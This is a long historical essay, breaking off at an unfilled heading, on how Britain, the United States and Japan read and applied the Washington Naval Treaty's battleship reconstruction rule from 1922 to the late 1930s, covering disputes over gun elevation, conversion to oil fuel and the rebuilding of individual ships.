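Bellairs asked in the Commons on 30 July 1924 whether Britain had told any other signatory that it would breach the treaty either to raise the elevation of capital ships' guns or to spend money on increasing their radius of action, the distance they could steam without refuelling. Arthur Ponsonby, a Foreign Office minister, replied that Britain had made representations to the United States and was making them to Japan (Hansard, 1924).

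This answer suggests, but does not prove, that Britain objected to both kinds of work. Bellairs had joined the two in his question with "or", so Ponsonby could truthfully have said yes if Britain had complained about only one. Someone had certainly raised the objection about fuel with the General Board, which argued in April 1924 that only a tortured reading of the word "reconstruction" could prevent the navy from converting coal-burning battleships to oil, the main way to increase their radius.

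Britain did not press the point about cruising radius as it did the one about gun elevation. In December 1924 Congress authorised oil-burning machinery and protection against torpedoes and aircraft for the six oldest battleships, and in February 1925 it voted funds for the work. The bill did not provide for increasing the guns' elevation.

The treaty's wording may help explain the difference, because the navy could describe a change of fuel as partly defensive. Schofield listed better underwater protection among the advantages of oil, along with longer radius and higher sustained speed, and the navy planned to use the new bulges as fuel tanks. The navy would have had much more difficulty presenting a longer-ranged 14-inch gun as a defence against submarines.

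### Was raising the guns reconstruction?

Britain considered the change in gun elevation a major alteration to the ships, which the treaty prohibited, while Japan considered it minor and therefore lawful. Hughes set out both views in a January 1925 letter to the House Naval Affairs Committee, which had asked whether any foreign government had protested. The King Country Chronicle's *Washington Arms Treaty* (1925) summarises the letter.

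Britain's reading fits the opening words of the rebuilding rule, which allowed reconstruction only to defend a ship against aircraft or submarines. Increasing the guns' elevation did not serve that purpose, so it was illegal if it was reconstruction. But Britain still had to show that the work was extensive enough to count as reconstruction.

The work involved more than tilting the guns higher on their pivots. Hughes himself had mentioned changes to the loading arrangements when he wrongly accused Britain of the same thing, and the British note referred to the turrets as well as the mountings. The $6.5 million cost for thirteen ships came to $500,000 each, about five times what the navy spent in a year on repairs to an average battleship. Schofield put the total at less than a sixth of the price of one new battleship, which would make the cost of altering each ship little more than one per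 cent of the cost of replacing it. The work was clearly more than routine repair and far less than building a new ship, so its cost does not settle whether the treaty allowed it.

Britain could also cite the rule's last sentence, which bans changing the "general type of mounting" of the main guns. This is a weak basis for the objection, because a two-gun turret that can point its guns higher is still a two-gun turret.

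Japan's reading avoids these difficulties because, if the work was not reconstruction, the opening words did not apply and the last sentence did not prohibit it. Its main weakness is that the word "minor" had no more support in the treaty than "major", so a government that could call any alteration minor could alter an old ship greatly in stages.

Each country's reading of the treaty also suited its own fleet. Britain's ships had been built with higher gun elevation than most American ones, and a ban on increasing it would have preserved that difference. Japan, if Bellairs was right, had already voted money to increase the elevation of its guns, and it did so when it rebuilt its battleships.

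The false report of 1922 was more serious to the British than Hughes may have realised. Britain held that the treaty banned the change, so it took the report as an accusation that it had broken the treaty within months of signing it, which may be why Geddes replied so quickly. An American who thought the change lawful would have read the report as news that a rival was getting ahead.

### Why the United States did not use a right it claimed

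Hughes agreed with Japan that the change was lawful, but he did not want the navy to make it. He told the committee that it might revive naval competition, which American policy was trying to reduce. He was concerned because the treaty's value to the United States depended on other countries also holding back, and any improvement that was legal for the American fleet was also legal for the British and Japanese fleets.

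Naval officers thought holding back was a mistake. Schofield told his audience that the treaty had ended competition only along specified lines and left it open along all others. He expected every navy to improve its fleet as far as the treaty allowed, and thought a country that stood still would lose its position. Retired Rear-Admiral W. L. Rodgers went further. *Naval Affairs* (1924) reports a speech he gave in Massachusetts that August, in which he called the British protest groundless. He advised the government to stand on its rights, since its judgement on the point carried as much authority as Britain's.

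The US Navy's best-known argument was that it needed longer gun range to achieve the agreed 5:5:3 ratio in practice. The treaty's text gives this argument little support, because the ratio applied to the tonnage of replacement ships, not to fighting power.

Wilbur conceded much of this to the House committee in the same week as Hughes's letter. *The American Navy* (Otago Daily Times, 1925) reports that he called the two navies equal in tonnage, although American capital ships were about two knots slower than British ones and had shorter-ranged guns. Committee member Fred Britten asked how the ships could then be equal. Wilbur replied that the ratio applied to tonnage, and that so many things affected a fleet's fighting ability that nobody could measure it before a battle. He also said that the United States had deliberately built slower ships to put the weight into armour and guns. Having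 made that choice, it could not easily claim compensation under the treaty for its ships' lack of speed.

The argument from parity could also have supported Britain. If the navy had raised the guns on all thirteen ships to 30 degrees, as the General Board wanted, it could have had up to eighteen ships firing at distances where Britain had only the Hood, and Britain would have had an equally good argument for raising its own guns. Schofield was more consistent because he did not rely on parity. He thought the navy should compare its ships with what they could become, "not what others have done".

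Wilbur told the committee that he could not recommend the work because of the administration's policy of economy. Britten then put off his bill for the $6.5 million until the next Congress.

President Calvin Coolidge gave a different reason the next day. Coolidge (1925), in *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, refused to argue about whether the treaty allowed the change: "Suppose we have; suppose we haven't." He thought treaties could not limit armaments unless the public supported the policy behind them. He expected people to see an increase in the elevation of American guns as the start of a return to competition, and he thought the loss of public support would eventually destroy the treaties.

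Coolidge's position avoided the legal question, which no court could answer, but it left the navy without guidance on which improvements were acceptable. A few weeks earlier Congress had approved bulges, deck protection and oil-burning machinery for six ships, which would also strengthen the American fleet. These changes differed from increasing gun elevation because the treaty named the first two and Britain was not seriously contesting the third.

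His other reasons for refusing were practical. He estimated that the work would cost $8 million, and he expected the ships to be obsolete before long because, he said, the treaty lasted ten years and was drawing to a close. The treaty actually ran until at least the end of 1936, and only the building holiday was to last ten years. The older battleships had more years ahead of them than he suggested, which made longer range more valuable.

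Later in January the Senate voted 45 to 22 against considering an appropriation for raising the guns. Senator Hale, who chaired the naval committee, told his colleagues that they could not act while a foreign government's protest was pending. The protest helped to stop the work by giving senators who disliked the cost or the policy a respectable reason to wait, even though Britain could not enforce its reading of the treaty and the American Secretary of State had rejected that reading in writing.

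There was also a deadlock over who should move first. Hale wanted the protest settled before Congress voted, but a month earlier, according to the Press' *Gun Elevations* (1924), the administration had declined to discuss the subject with Britain until Congress decided whether to provide the money.

### How Britain's objection lapsed

The navy continued its campaign in the spring of 1925 with a pamphlet that answered the British legal argument in detail and called for the whole modernisation programme to start at once. A board under Admiral Edward Eberle studying the future of naval aviation also asked for the complete modernisation of every battleship that needed it. In 1926 the House of Representatives voted down another proposal to increase gun elevation.

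By January 1927, opinion in Congress had shifted towards raising the guns of the thirteen ships. The House Naval Affairs Committee reported that this would not conflict even with the spirit of the treaty, though it left the decision to the President. According to the Poverty Bay Herald, the committee thought that foreign building programmes had upset the treaty ratios, and members who had opposed the plan the year before now seemed to favour it. Much of that building was in cruisers, so competition in cruisers had weakened the case for limiting changes to old battleships.

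The committee expected the oldest ships to reach only about 24,000 yards, so it must have had a smaller change in mind for them than for the Oklahoma and the Nevada. On 2 March 1927 Congress authorised the modernisation of those two, and the yards raised their guns' maximum elevation to 30 degrees.

On 31 December 1927 Frank Kellogg, Hughes's successor as Secretary of State, formally denied the old story about British guns, which had resurfaced that winter. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Elevation of Guns* (1928), he also denied that Britain had objected to the United States increasing the elevation of its guns.

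Taken literally, the second denial was wrong. Hughes had described the British objection to Congress in 1925, and Ponsonby had confirmed it in the Commons. *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1924*, the State Department's published correspondence, has a chapter headed "Remonstrance by Great Britain". Kellogg probably meant that Britain had not objected to the current plans. If so, the objection had lapsed between January 1925, when Hale described it as pending, and the end of 1927.

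Officials in London did not contradict him. The Wairarapa Daily Times' *British Navy* (1928) reports that they welcomed the American statement and hoped it would end a rumour that had repeatedly harmed Anglo-American relations. They seem to have meant the rumour about British guns, but if the British government still believed the American work was illegal, it had a good opportunity to say so. Britain appears to have stopped objecting without formally withdrawing its objection. Rodgers had predicted in 1924 that Britain would not keep insisting on it.

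In June 1930, after the London Naval Conference, Captain Crookshank, an MP, was still seeking clarity and asked the Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, whether the conference had reached an agreement on the elevation of American guns. MacDonald referred him to a statement that the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the navy, had made on 15 May (Hansard, 1930). Crookshank asked whether anyone had signed anything, and MacDonald repeated that the First Lord had explained it fully. The exchange suggests that any understanding about elevation was not part of the signed treaty, which is consistent with Osprey Publishing's account of an informal agreement at London to allow more extensive modernisation.

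Britain later made the same change. In the 1930s, when the Admiralty could not yet replace its older battleships, it raised the elevation limit of their 15-inch guns, as NavWeaps records in its entry on the gun.

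## American and British rebuilding, 1924 to 1941

The General Board wanted longer-ranged guns on thirteen of the older American battleships. American yards rebuilt all thirteen between 1925 and 1934, starting with the oldest, but gave only seven the longer range. Britain mainly added bulges to its ships in the 1920s. From 1934 it rebuilt four ships much more thoroughly, with new engines, thicker decks and guns that elevated to 30 degrees.

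### The six coal-burning ships

The American programme began with the Florida, Utah, Wyoming, Arkansas, New York and Texas, which still burned coal. The bill to rebuild them passed the House of Representatives by only 168 votes to 138 on 28 May 1924, according to Voteview's *68th Congress > House > Vote 113*. Senator King of Utah blocked it in June and tried again in December, but the Senate overruled him and passed it by voice vote. Time's *Naval Improvement* put the whole bill at $111 million, most of it for eight new cruisers. The six battleships would cost $18 million, or $3 million each. The President could suspend the work if a new disarmament conference met.

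Each ship received bulges, thicker decks and oil-fired boilers. On the *Texas*, six oil-fired boilers replaced fourteen coal-fired ones, and the bulges widened the hull from 95 feet to 106. The locks of the Panama Canal are 110 feet wide, so the ship could hardly have been any wider and still fit through them. *Time* magazine described the new deck armour as protection against both bombs and plunging fire, although the treaty mentioned air attack and not plunging fire.

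By May 1926 the yards were at work on the Florida, Arkansas and Texas and expected to finish them in November. Work on the other three was due to start from September. All six were back in service by the end of 1927, but under the London treaty of 1930 the United States scrapped the Florida, turned the Utah into a target ship and made the Wyoming a training ship.

### Burning oil under a defensive clause

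The rebuilding rule did not mention boilers or fuel. Time reported in 1924 that British Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald had told the House of Commons that installing oil-burning boilers in the six ships would violate the treaty, but Britain never pressed this objection hard.

The American government was at first unsure whether the treaty allowed the conversion. On 11 April 1924 Coolidge told reporters that the Secretaries of the Navy and State were still considering the question. He added that, somewhat regardless of the treaty, he did not want to do anything that would increase spending on naval armaments in the United States or elsewhere. Thomas Butler, chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, consulted the State Department before his committee sent the bill to the House.

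The simplest defence of the conversion was that replacing a worn-out boiler is maintenance. Time's account of the bill described the work this way, and the boilers were in such poor condition that several battleships had failed in manoeuvres in the Caribbean that winter. No government claimed that the treaty required a navy to keep using failing boilers until it could replace the ships. This argument justifies new boilers better than it justifies a new fuel, because the navy could have bought coal-burning ones, though few owners replacing a boiler in 1925 would have chosen that older type.

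The navy would have wanted oil fuel even without the submarine threat, but it could also present the conversion to oil as part of the protection against torpedoes. Oil stored in the bulges would help absorb an explosion, and replacing fourteen boilers with six left more room in the hull for protective bulkheads. If the conversion was part of the work on underwater defence, it was legal even if every reconstruction needed a defensive purpose.

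The General Board preferred to argue that a change of fuel was not "reconstruction". Congress did not have to choose between these arguments. The Senate Committee on Naval Affairs' report *To Authorize Certain Alterations to the Six Coal-Burning Battleships* (1926) listed the approved work as protection against submarine attack, "antiair attack deck protection" and conversion to oil. The first two phrases come almost word for word from the treaty. Conversion to oil has no counterpart there, but the committee gave it the same standing.

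Some British observers thought the treaty left the Americans little room to modernize their ships. A comment reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Great Britain* (1924) said it was unclear how "any really effective modernizing" could avoid infringing it. That would have been true if the rule had barred all work on machinery, because a ship with bulges, thicker decks and its old boilers would have been safer but slower, and no more reliable. The conversion succeeded mainly because the maintenance argument was plausible and Britain had no court in which to challenge it.

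### Catapults and fire control

Congress paid for other improvements during the same refits. The New York and Texas received new fire-control systems, which helped their crews aim the guns. In 1926 the Senate committee also recommended catapults for all six ships, at a total cost of up to $1.35 million.

The six battleships already carried aircraft but could not launch them from the deck. A ship had to stop and lower its aircraft to the water, and the pilot could take off only if the sea was fairly smooth. The navy had not asked for catapults in 1924 because the existing compressed-air type was unsuitable for mounting on a turret, the only place on these ships with enough room. By 1926 it had a powder-charge catapult that could sit on a turret. The yards still had to alter the mainmasts and move some of the anti-aircraft guns to make room.

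The treaty's list of permitted work did not include catapults or fire control. A lawyer might have argued that catapults were defensive because aircraft could search for submarines, but the aircraft were best known for correcting a ship's gunfire at long range. The committee justified the expense by saying that catapults would make the ships more efficient and would be cheaper to install while the ships were already in the yard, and it did not argue that the treaty allowed them.

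### The seven ships with longer-ranged guns

The next seven ships had been built to burn oil, so they did not need converting from coal. Each ship received bulges, thicker decks and guns that could elevate to 30 degrees. The costs in the table are approximate, and the last column compares each ship's tonnage in the treaty with the standard displacement the navy listed after the rebuilding.

| Ships | Years in the yard | Cost per ship | Gun elevation | Main machinery changes | Listed tonnage, before and after |
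|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Utah, Wyoming, Arkansas, New York, Texas | 1925–27 | $3 million, plus catapults | 15°, unchanged | Oil-fired boilers | Little change |
| Nevada, Oklahoma | 1927–30 | About $7 million | 15° to 30° | New boilers; new turbines in the Nevada only | 27,500 to about 29,000 |
| Pennsylvania, Arizona | 1929–31 | About $7 million | 15° to 30° | New boilers and some new turbines | 31,400 to about 33,000 |
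| New Mexico, Mississippi, Idaho | 1931–34 | About $10 million | 15° to 30° | New boilers and turbines | 32,000 to about 33,300 |

The Nevada's new turbines came from the North Dakota, a ship the United States gave up under the treaty. The Oklahoma kept its original piston engines. Naval Gazing's *The Standard Type* (2018), a history of these classes, says that by the late 1930s the engines were hard to use and the navy considered the Oklahoma by far the least useful ship of its type. Rebuilding the two ships cost more than Congress had planned, and it raised their spending limit in *An Act To authorize an increase in the limit of cost* (1929).

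The three ships of the New Mexico class received the most extensive work. The New Mexico had been the navy's first battleship with turbo-electric drive, in which steam turbines generate electricity for motors that turn the propellers. The yard replaced this system with turbines that drove the propellers through gears. The class could then make about 22 knots, roughly a knot more than before, despite the added width of their bulges. The navy could argue that a ship with bulges needed more power to keep its old speed, but that does not explain the increase in speed.

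The increases in the table may understate the real ones, because the older ratings in the treaty included some fuel and the later figures did not. Every listed increase is well within the 3,000-ton allowance, and the Nevada's is 1,500 tons. But if her old rating included more than 1,500 tons of fuel, and the other loads were the same, her real increase was over 3,000 tons. No other government had the figures needed to check this.

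#### A stronger gun of the same calibre

According to NavWeaps, the navy also enlarged the chambers of its older 14-inch guns to hold a bigger propellant charge. The guns could then fire a 1,500-pound armour-piercing shell, about 7 per cent heavier than the old one, at nearly the same speed. The Nevada class received powered rammers, which pushed shells into the guns faster than the crew could by hand.

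The treaty's ban on changing the main guns did not cover shell weight or charge size. The navy could therefore legally make each hit more destructive while keeping the same number of 14-inch guns in each turret.

With the new shell, a gun raised to 30 degrees could reach about 34,300 yards, compared with about 23,000 at 15 degrees. Shells also fell much more steeply at longer range, at an angle of 17 degrees at 20,000 yards and nearly 42 degrees at 34,000. According to American estimates from 1942, the shell could penetrate 2 inches of deck armour at 13,500 yards, 4 inches at 24,500 and 6 inches at 31,500.

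These estimates also show that deck armour, which the treaty allowed only against aircraft, could have protected a ship from shells across several thousand more yards. The Nevada was built with a 3-inch armoured deck, and her rebuilding added about 2 inches. By interpolation between the estimates, a shell from a gun like her own could pierce 3 inches of deck from about 19,000 yards, but 5 inches only from about 28,000. The real gain was somewhat less than this 9,000-yard difference, because two plates laid together resist a shell less well than one plate of the same total thickness.

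The New York and Texas carried the same calibre of gun but missed most of these improvements. Their shell hoists could not lift the longer new shell, so the navy made a version with a shorter nose. Some reference books say that the navy increased the maximum elevation of these ships' guns to 30 degrees in November 1941, but the NavWeaps entry, citing its writer's 1984 inspection of the Texas, reports that her guns still could not elevate beyond 15 degrees.

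The navy made no comparable changes before 1941 to the five newest American battleships, which already had 30-degree guns.

### The carriers Lexington and Saratoga

The United States applied the rebuilding rule more boldly to two unfinished battlecruisers, the Lexington and Saratoga. They were about one-third complete when work stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the treaty was signed. Article IX let each country convert two such ships into aircraft carriers displacing up to 33,000 tons, while other carriers were limited to 27,000.

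That limit was too low for the ship the navy wanted. A preliminary design sent to the Secretary of the Navy in April 1922, which the Naval Historical Center reproduces, gave a normal displacement of 38,830 tons, or 33,000 by the treaty's definition. Later estimates put the treaty figure at nearly 36,000. The designers could have saved the weight by halving the engine power, but this would have made the ship about 7 knots slower, and the navy refused.

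The United States added the rebuilding rule's 3,000-ton allowance, which covered carriers as well as battleships, to the 33,000-ton limit in Article IX, and designed the carriers Lexington and Saratoga to displace 36,000 tons. They entered service at that weight in 1927.

Official US lists gave each ship's displacement as 33,000 tons, with a note that this excluded the weight allowed for defence under the rebuilding rule. A foreign naval attaché could work out from the note that the ships might displace up to 36,000 tons, though the lists did not give that total.

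#### Whether the reading holds

The treaty's wording makes the American reading difficult to defend. The rule limits how a country may reconstruct "retained" ships and lets it add protection to "existing tonnage". The Lexington and Saratoga were unfinished, and the United States was still deciding their final form. Article VIII, in the treaty text on ibiblio, refers to carrier tonnage "in existence or building" in November 1921. The negotiators therefore knew how to include unfinished ships but did not do so in the rebuilding rule.

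The rule also applied to increases in displacement, and a ship still on the slipway had no finished displacement to increase. The designers could therefore choose which 3,000 tons to count as protection against bombs and torpedoes, and use the full 33,000 for everything else.

The best argument for the American reading is that the United States could have completed both ships at 33,000 tons and added 3,000 tons of bulges and deck armour in a later refit. If the rule plainly allowed that, requiring two stages would have wasted money without making the finished ships any smaller. The argument works only if the navy could have left out 3,000 tons of protection at first and still had a usable ship of the same speed and size. The argument also could not justify building a new carrier above the limit, because a new hull was not existing tonnage under any reading.

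The extra weight also mattered for the navy's other carriers, because the treaty capped American carriers at 135,000 tons in total. The navy counted the Lexington and Saratoga at 33,000 tons each, which left 69,000 tons, and it planned to divide this into five ships of 13,800 tons. Counting the two at their real displacement would have left only 63,000 tons. The 6,000-ton difference was almost half the tonnage of one planned ship.

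No other signatory effectively challenged the reading, but it did not save the United States money. *Increase in Limit of Cost of Naval Vessels*, a U.S. Senate report of March 1927, dealt with a proposal to raise the spending limit for each carrier from $34 million to $40 million.

### The Renown's new belt and the British bulges

Britain's first large project under the treaty was the reconstruction of the battlecruiser Renown, which had entered service in 1916 with a 6-inch belt, very thin for a capital ship. Work on her resumed in 1923, and by 1926 Portsmouth dockyard had given her a 9-inch belt, thicker decks and bulges, for just under £1 million. The new belt was legal only because the treaty made a special exception for Renown by name.

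The other British work of the 1920s was easier to justify. The five battleships of the Queen Elizabeth class, completed in 1915 and 1916, each had eight 15-inch guns. Starting with the Warspite in 1924, the dockyards fitted them with bulges that widened the hull from about 90 feet to 104. They also joined the two funnels into one to keep smoke away from the men directing the guns. The treaty permitted the bulges. Joining the funnels had no defensive purpose under the rule, but the change was small enough to pass as an ordinary refit.

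Bulges did not fix thin decks or old engines. The London treaty of 1930 extended the building holiday, so the Admiralty had to keep ships from the First World War in service much longer than planned. It added deck armour over the Barham's magazines between 1931 and 1934, and then planned a far more ambitious rebuild for the Warspite.

### The Warspite, step by step

The Warspite entered Portsmouth dockyard in March 1934 and stayed there for three years. The work cost about £2.4 million. The yard removed the engines, the boilers and most of the superstructure, but kept the hull, the side armour, the bulges and the four main turrets.

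The new machinery made much of the rest of the rebuilding possible. Six modern boilers replaced twenty-four old ones, and geared turbines replaced turbines that had driven the propellers directly. The gears let the turbines spin fast while the propellers turned slowly, which made both more efficient. The new plant was about 1,500 tons lighter and produced slightly more power. At nearly 24 knots, the ship now burned 27 tons of oil an hour instead of 41.

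The yard then added about 1,100 tons of armour, most of it on the decks. It bolted 4 inches of new plate over the magazines and 2.5 inches over the machinery, on top of the existing 1-inch deck. It removed four of the ship's 6-inch anti-destroyer guns to make room for more anti-aircraft guns. It also fitted a catapult and hangars for aircraft, and a new tower for the bridge and fire control.

Workmen modified all four turrets so that the 15-inch guns could elevate to 30 degrees. This extended their range from 24,300 yards to about 30,300, based on figures the Admiralty had given Parliament in 1923. A new shell with a longer nose later increased the range to more than 32,000 yards.

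| Warspite | Before 1934 | After 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers | 24 | 6 |
| Engine power | 75,000 horsepower | 80,000 horsepower |
| Oil burned per hour at nearly 24 knots | 41 tons | 27 tons |
| Deck over magazines | 1 inch | 5 inches |
| Deck over machinery | 1 inch | 3.5 inches |
| Main guns | Eight 15-inch | Eight 15-inch |
| Main gun elevation | 20° | 30° |
| 6-inch guns | 12 | 8 |
| 4-inch anti-aircraft guns | 4 | 8 |
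| Top speed | About 24 knots | Just under 24 knots |

*The deck figures are for the main armoured deck and leave out thinner plating above it.*

Whether the Warspite stayed within the 3,000-ton limit depends on the starting displacement used. Her standard displacement after the rebuild was about 31,300 tons, 3,800 more than the 27,500 listed in the treaty. However, the treaty figure was in "legend tons", which were too low by an average of about 2,250 tons a ship across the British fleet. If that average applied to the Warspite, she started at about 29,750 tons and gained about 1,550.

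The lighter engines partly explain that result, since they saved more weight than the new armour added. If the treaty limited the net increase in displacement, the work of the 1930s might have used little or none of the allowance. If it limited the weight of the protection itself, all 1,100 tons of armour counted, and the ship complied only if her bulges weighed no more than 1,900 tons.

### The Renown again, the Valiant and the Queen Elizabeth

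The Renown went back to Portsmouth in September 1936, ten years after the yard had finished her new belt. Eight boilers replaced her original forty-two, and the new machinery saved about 2,800 tons. As on the Warspite, the yard used much of the saved weight for deck armour and raised the main guns' maximum elevation from 20 degrees to 30. It also replaced all her smaller guns with twenty 4.5-inch guns that could fire at both aircraft and ships. The work cost about £3.1 million, three times as much as the first rebuild, and lasted until September 1939.

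The navy began rebuilding the Valiant in March 1937 and the Queen Elizabeth in August. Both ships received new engines, thicker decks, main guns that could elevate to 30 degrees, and the same battery of 4.5-inch guns as the Renown. The Valiant was ready in late 1939. The Queen Elizabeth was still at Portsmouth when German air raids threatened the dockyard, so the navy moved her to Rosyth in Scotland and completed her in January 1941. The Admiralty had also intended to rebuild the Hood but could not spare her before the war began.

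### The British work that the treaty still governed

The Washington treaty expired on 31 December 1936, so its rebuilding rule never applied to the second rebuild of the Valiant or the Queen Elizabeth. It applied to about the first three months of the Renown's second rebuild, when the yard could have done little more than strip the ship. The Warspite is the important case because she spent almost three years in the yard while the treaty was in force.

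Britain could defend most of the Warspite's rebuild on the same grounds as the American conversions to oil. The deck armour and anti-aircraft guns were for defence against aircraft. The boilers and turbines were nearly twenty years old, so replacing them could count as maintenance, and the new machinery freed the weight that went into the decks. This argument for new machinery is stronger for the Warspite, whose speed hardly changed, than for the New Mexico class, whose new engines also made the ships faster.

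The changes to the Warspite's guns were harder to justify under the treaty. In 1934 Portsmouth was altering her turrets so that her 15-inch guns could fire 6,000 yards further, which was not needed to defend her against bombs or torpedoes. Britain had told the United States in 1924 that altering turrets in this way was illegal reconstruction, and the treaty's wording had not changed since.

Britain's practical justification for increasing gun elevation was that other navies had already done so. By March 1934 the United States had rebuilt or was rebuilding seven ships with guns that could elevate to 30 degrees, and the governments had informally agreed in London in 1930 to tolerate more extensive modernisation. A British official could reasonably have argued that the signatories' conduct had settled the meaning of the rule, but this would have differed from Britain's 1924 argument and conceded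 that the American view of gun elevation had prevailed.

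## Japan's two rounds of rebuilding, 1924 to 1940

Japan rebuilt all ten of the capital ships it kept under the treaty. In the first round, which began in 1924, the yards gave the four Kongo-class ships bulges and thicker decks, and the ships lost speed. The second round, which began in 1930, covered all ten ships and went much further, with new engines, longer hulls and guns that could elevate higher. It left every class at least 4,000 tons heavier than its treaty figure. The navy did nearly all of this work before the treaty lapsed on 31 December 1936.

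### The Kongo class, 1924 to 1931

The Kongo, Hiei, Haruna and Kirishima were battlecruisers completed between 1913 and 1915, the oldest capital ships Japan had kept. They could steam at 27.5 knots, but their decks were only about 1.4 to 2.2 inches thick. Work started on the Haruna in 1924 and then on her sister ships. The yards thickened the armoured deck to about 5 inches over the magazines and 3 inches over the engines. They also added 3 inches of armour to the turret roofs and to the barbettes, the armoured cylinders beneath the turrets.

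| Kongo | As completed, 1913 | After the first rebuilding, 1931 | After the second rebuilding, 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 27,500 tons, with some fuel | 29,330 tons standard | 31,720 tons standard |
| Boilers | 36 | 10 | 8 |
| Engine power | 64,000 horsepower | 64,000 horsepower | 136,000 horsepower |
| Top speed | 27.5 knots | 25.9 knots | 30.5 knots |
| Fuel | 4,000 tons of coal, 1,000 of oil | 2,661 tons of coal, 3,292 of oil | 6,330 tons of oil |
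| Main gun elevation | 25° (20° in her sisters) | 33° | 33° |
| Overall length | 704 feet | 704 feet | 728 feet |

The ships became slower because the same engine power had to push a wider and heavier hull. Battlecruisers gave up armour for speed, and the rebuilding partly reversed this. According to Osprey Publishing, the three finished ships were protected almost as well as battleships. On 1 June 1931 the navy reclassified them as battleships and stopped using the term battlecruiser.

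The turbines stayed in the first rebuilding, but the Naval Historical Society of Australia records that the Kongo received new boilers. Osprey's statement that the navy had to leave the propulsion system alone is therefore only partly right. Ten boilers replaced her original thirty-six, and the ship could carry more oil and less coal. These changes increased the class's range by about 12 per cent at 14 knots and let the yards remove the front funnel, whose smoke had bothered the men on the bridge. If Japanese officials thought the treaty barred improvements to old engines, they must have read it as allowing new boilers but not new turbines, a distinction that is not in the text. They may also have left the turbines in place to save money.

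The yards also raised the main guns' maximum elevation to 33 degrees. In the three ships that had started at 20 degrees, this extended the range from about 27,000 yards to nearly 39,000, some 4,000 yards beyond that of the rebuilt American 14-inch guns. The Haruna was already in the yard in January 1925, when Charles Evans Hughes advised Congress against raising American guns. Japan considered the change minor and lawful, and went ahead with it even while the United States held back.

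#### Did the first round stay within 3,000 tons?

The Kongo's displacement increased by 1,830 tons from the 27,500 tons listed in the treaty, well within the 3,000-ton limit. But Japan's figure of 27,500 tons was for normal displacement, which included part of the fuel, while the later figure was for standard displacement, which included none. The ship's standard displacement before the work was about 26,330 tons, so the increase in standard displacement was about 3,000 tons.

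The Naval Historical Society of Australia puts the added armour at about 4,000 tons. Some histories conclude from this that Japan broke the treaty in the 1920s, which is correct only if the limit applied to the weight of the new protection itself. The phrase "increase of displacement thus effected" fits the net increase better, and the yards also removed weight, including twenty-six boilers. A net increase of exactly 3,000 tons also suggests that the designers, or the officials who declared the figure, read the limit as a net one and worked to it.

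### What the London treaty of 1930 changed

The London treaty of 22 April 1930 extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. It still let France and Italy build the ships they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. It also let a navy keep an old ship until it built the replacement, even if the Washington timetable required scrapping sooner (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

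This made rebuilding more worthwhile. Under the 1922 timetable, Japan would have scrapped the Kongo in 1934, the Hiei and Haruna in 1935 and the Kirishima in 1936, so new engines for them would have been a poor investment. Now the ships had to serve beyond 1936, with no successors under construction.

The extension also saved money. British Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Commons on 15 May 1930 that without it Britain would have needed five new battleships in commission before 1936 and five more on the way. He put the saving at about £50 million (Hansard, 1930). Britain could have rebuilt its whole battle line for less than that at £2.4 million per ship, the later cost of rebuilding the Warspite.

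#### The Hiei becomes a training ship

The London treaty cut Japan's capital ships from ten to nine. Japan could keep the Hiei, which had only recently begun her own reconstruction, if it reduced her to a training ship. It had to remove:

- one of her four main turrets, since the treaty let a training ship keep three;
- the side armour between the foremost and aftermost barbettes, and the armoured conning tower;
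- the torpedo tubes;
- the boilers she did not need for a speed of 18 knots;
- any ammunition beyond what target practice required.

Japan also agreed not to use Hiei for combat. When she was reclassified as a training ship in December 1932, she still had her hull, her turbines and three-quarters of her main guns. The 1930 London Naval Treaty required Japan to remove her fourth turret and armour belt, but not to destroy them. If Japan kept the parts or could make new ones, it could return her to the battle line once the treaty ended.

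#### A better measure, but no duty to use it on rebuilt ships

Article 6 of the London treaty applied the definition of standard displacement to every surface warship. This fixed one weakness of the 1922 treaty, which had let existing ships keep whatever tonnage ratings their own navies used. But Article 10, which made governments report the tonnage and dimensions of most new warships, left capital ships to the Washington rules, whose reporting requirements did not cover rebuilding. Japan therefore had to state its battleships' tonnage on a common basis, but did not have to announce a new figure when rebuilding made a ship heavier.

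### Did the powers agree to allow more rebuilding?

Osprey Publishing reports that the governments informally agreed at London to allow more extensive modernisation. If so, the other signatories had consented to Japan's rebuilding work of the 1930s.

The London treaty's articles on capital ships do not support Osprey's claim. They deal with the holiday and the disposal of surplus ships, and leave the rebuilding clause unchanged. Their one new rule on altering existing ships tightened the limits by barring any capital ship in existence on 1 April 1930 from receiving a deck or platform for landing aircraft. The negotiators could evidently agree on a written rule about alterations when they wanted one. MacDonald told the Commons that the conference had left battleships to the Washington treaty "except on two points", the early scrapping of surplus ships and the longer holiday.

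The British and American governments also denied making any side agreement. On 2 June 1930 Colonel Gretton, an MP, asked whether the British government had any understanding with another conference power that was not in the treaty, and MacDonald answered, "None." Major Ross then asked whether MacDonald knew of statements in America that Britain and the United States had agreed on modernising American battleships (Hansard (1930)). In Washington, President Herbert Hoover said there was "not one scintilla of agreement or obligation" outside the treaty.

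These denials are not conclusive. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee was worried about secret understandings, and on 12 June it claimed the right to see all the negotiating papers. Admitting to a private bargain could have endangered the treaty's approval. MacDonald's answers were also not entirely consistent. Three days after saying there was no understanding, he answered Captain Crookshank's question about American gun elevation by pointing to the First Lord's statement instead of simply saying there was no agreement. According to Hansard, Crookshank complained that it was always better to have such things in writing.

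Britain may have indicated that it would no longer object to the Americans raising their guns, without either country promising anything. That would explain all of this, because MacDonald and Hoover could truthfully deny an agreement while American reporters and later historians could reasonably call it an understanding. It would have covered much less than Osprey suggests, because the exchanges in Parliament concerned only American ships and included nothing about new engines, longer hulls or consent to Japan's plans.

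Japan's timetable also weakens Osprey's account. The usual date for the start of the Fuso's reconstruction is 12 April 1930, ten days before the delegates signed the London treaty, so the navy must have planned the first stage before the conference ended. The longer building holiday better explains what followed, because it gave Japan a strong reason to improve its old ships whether or not anyone had agreed to the improvements.

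### The second round, 1930 to 1940

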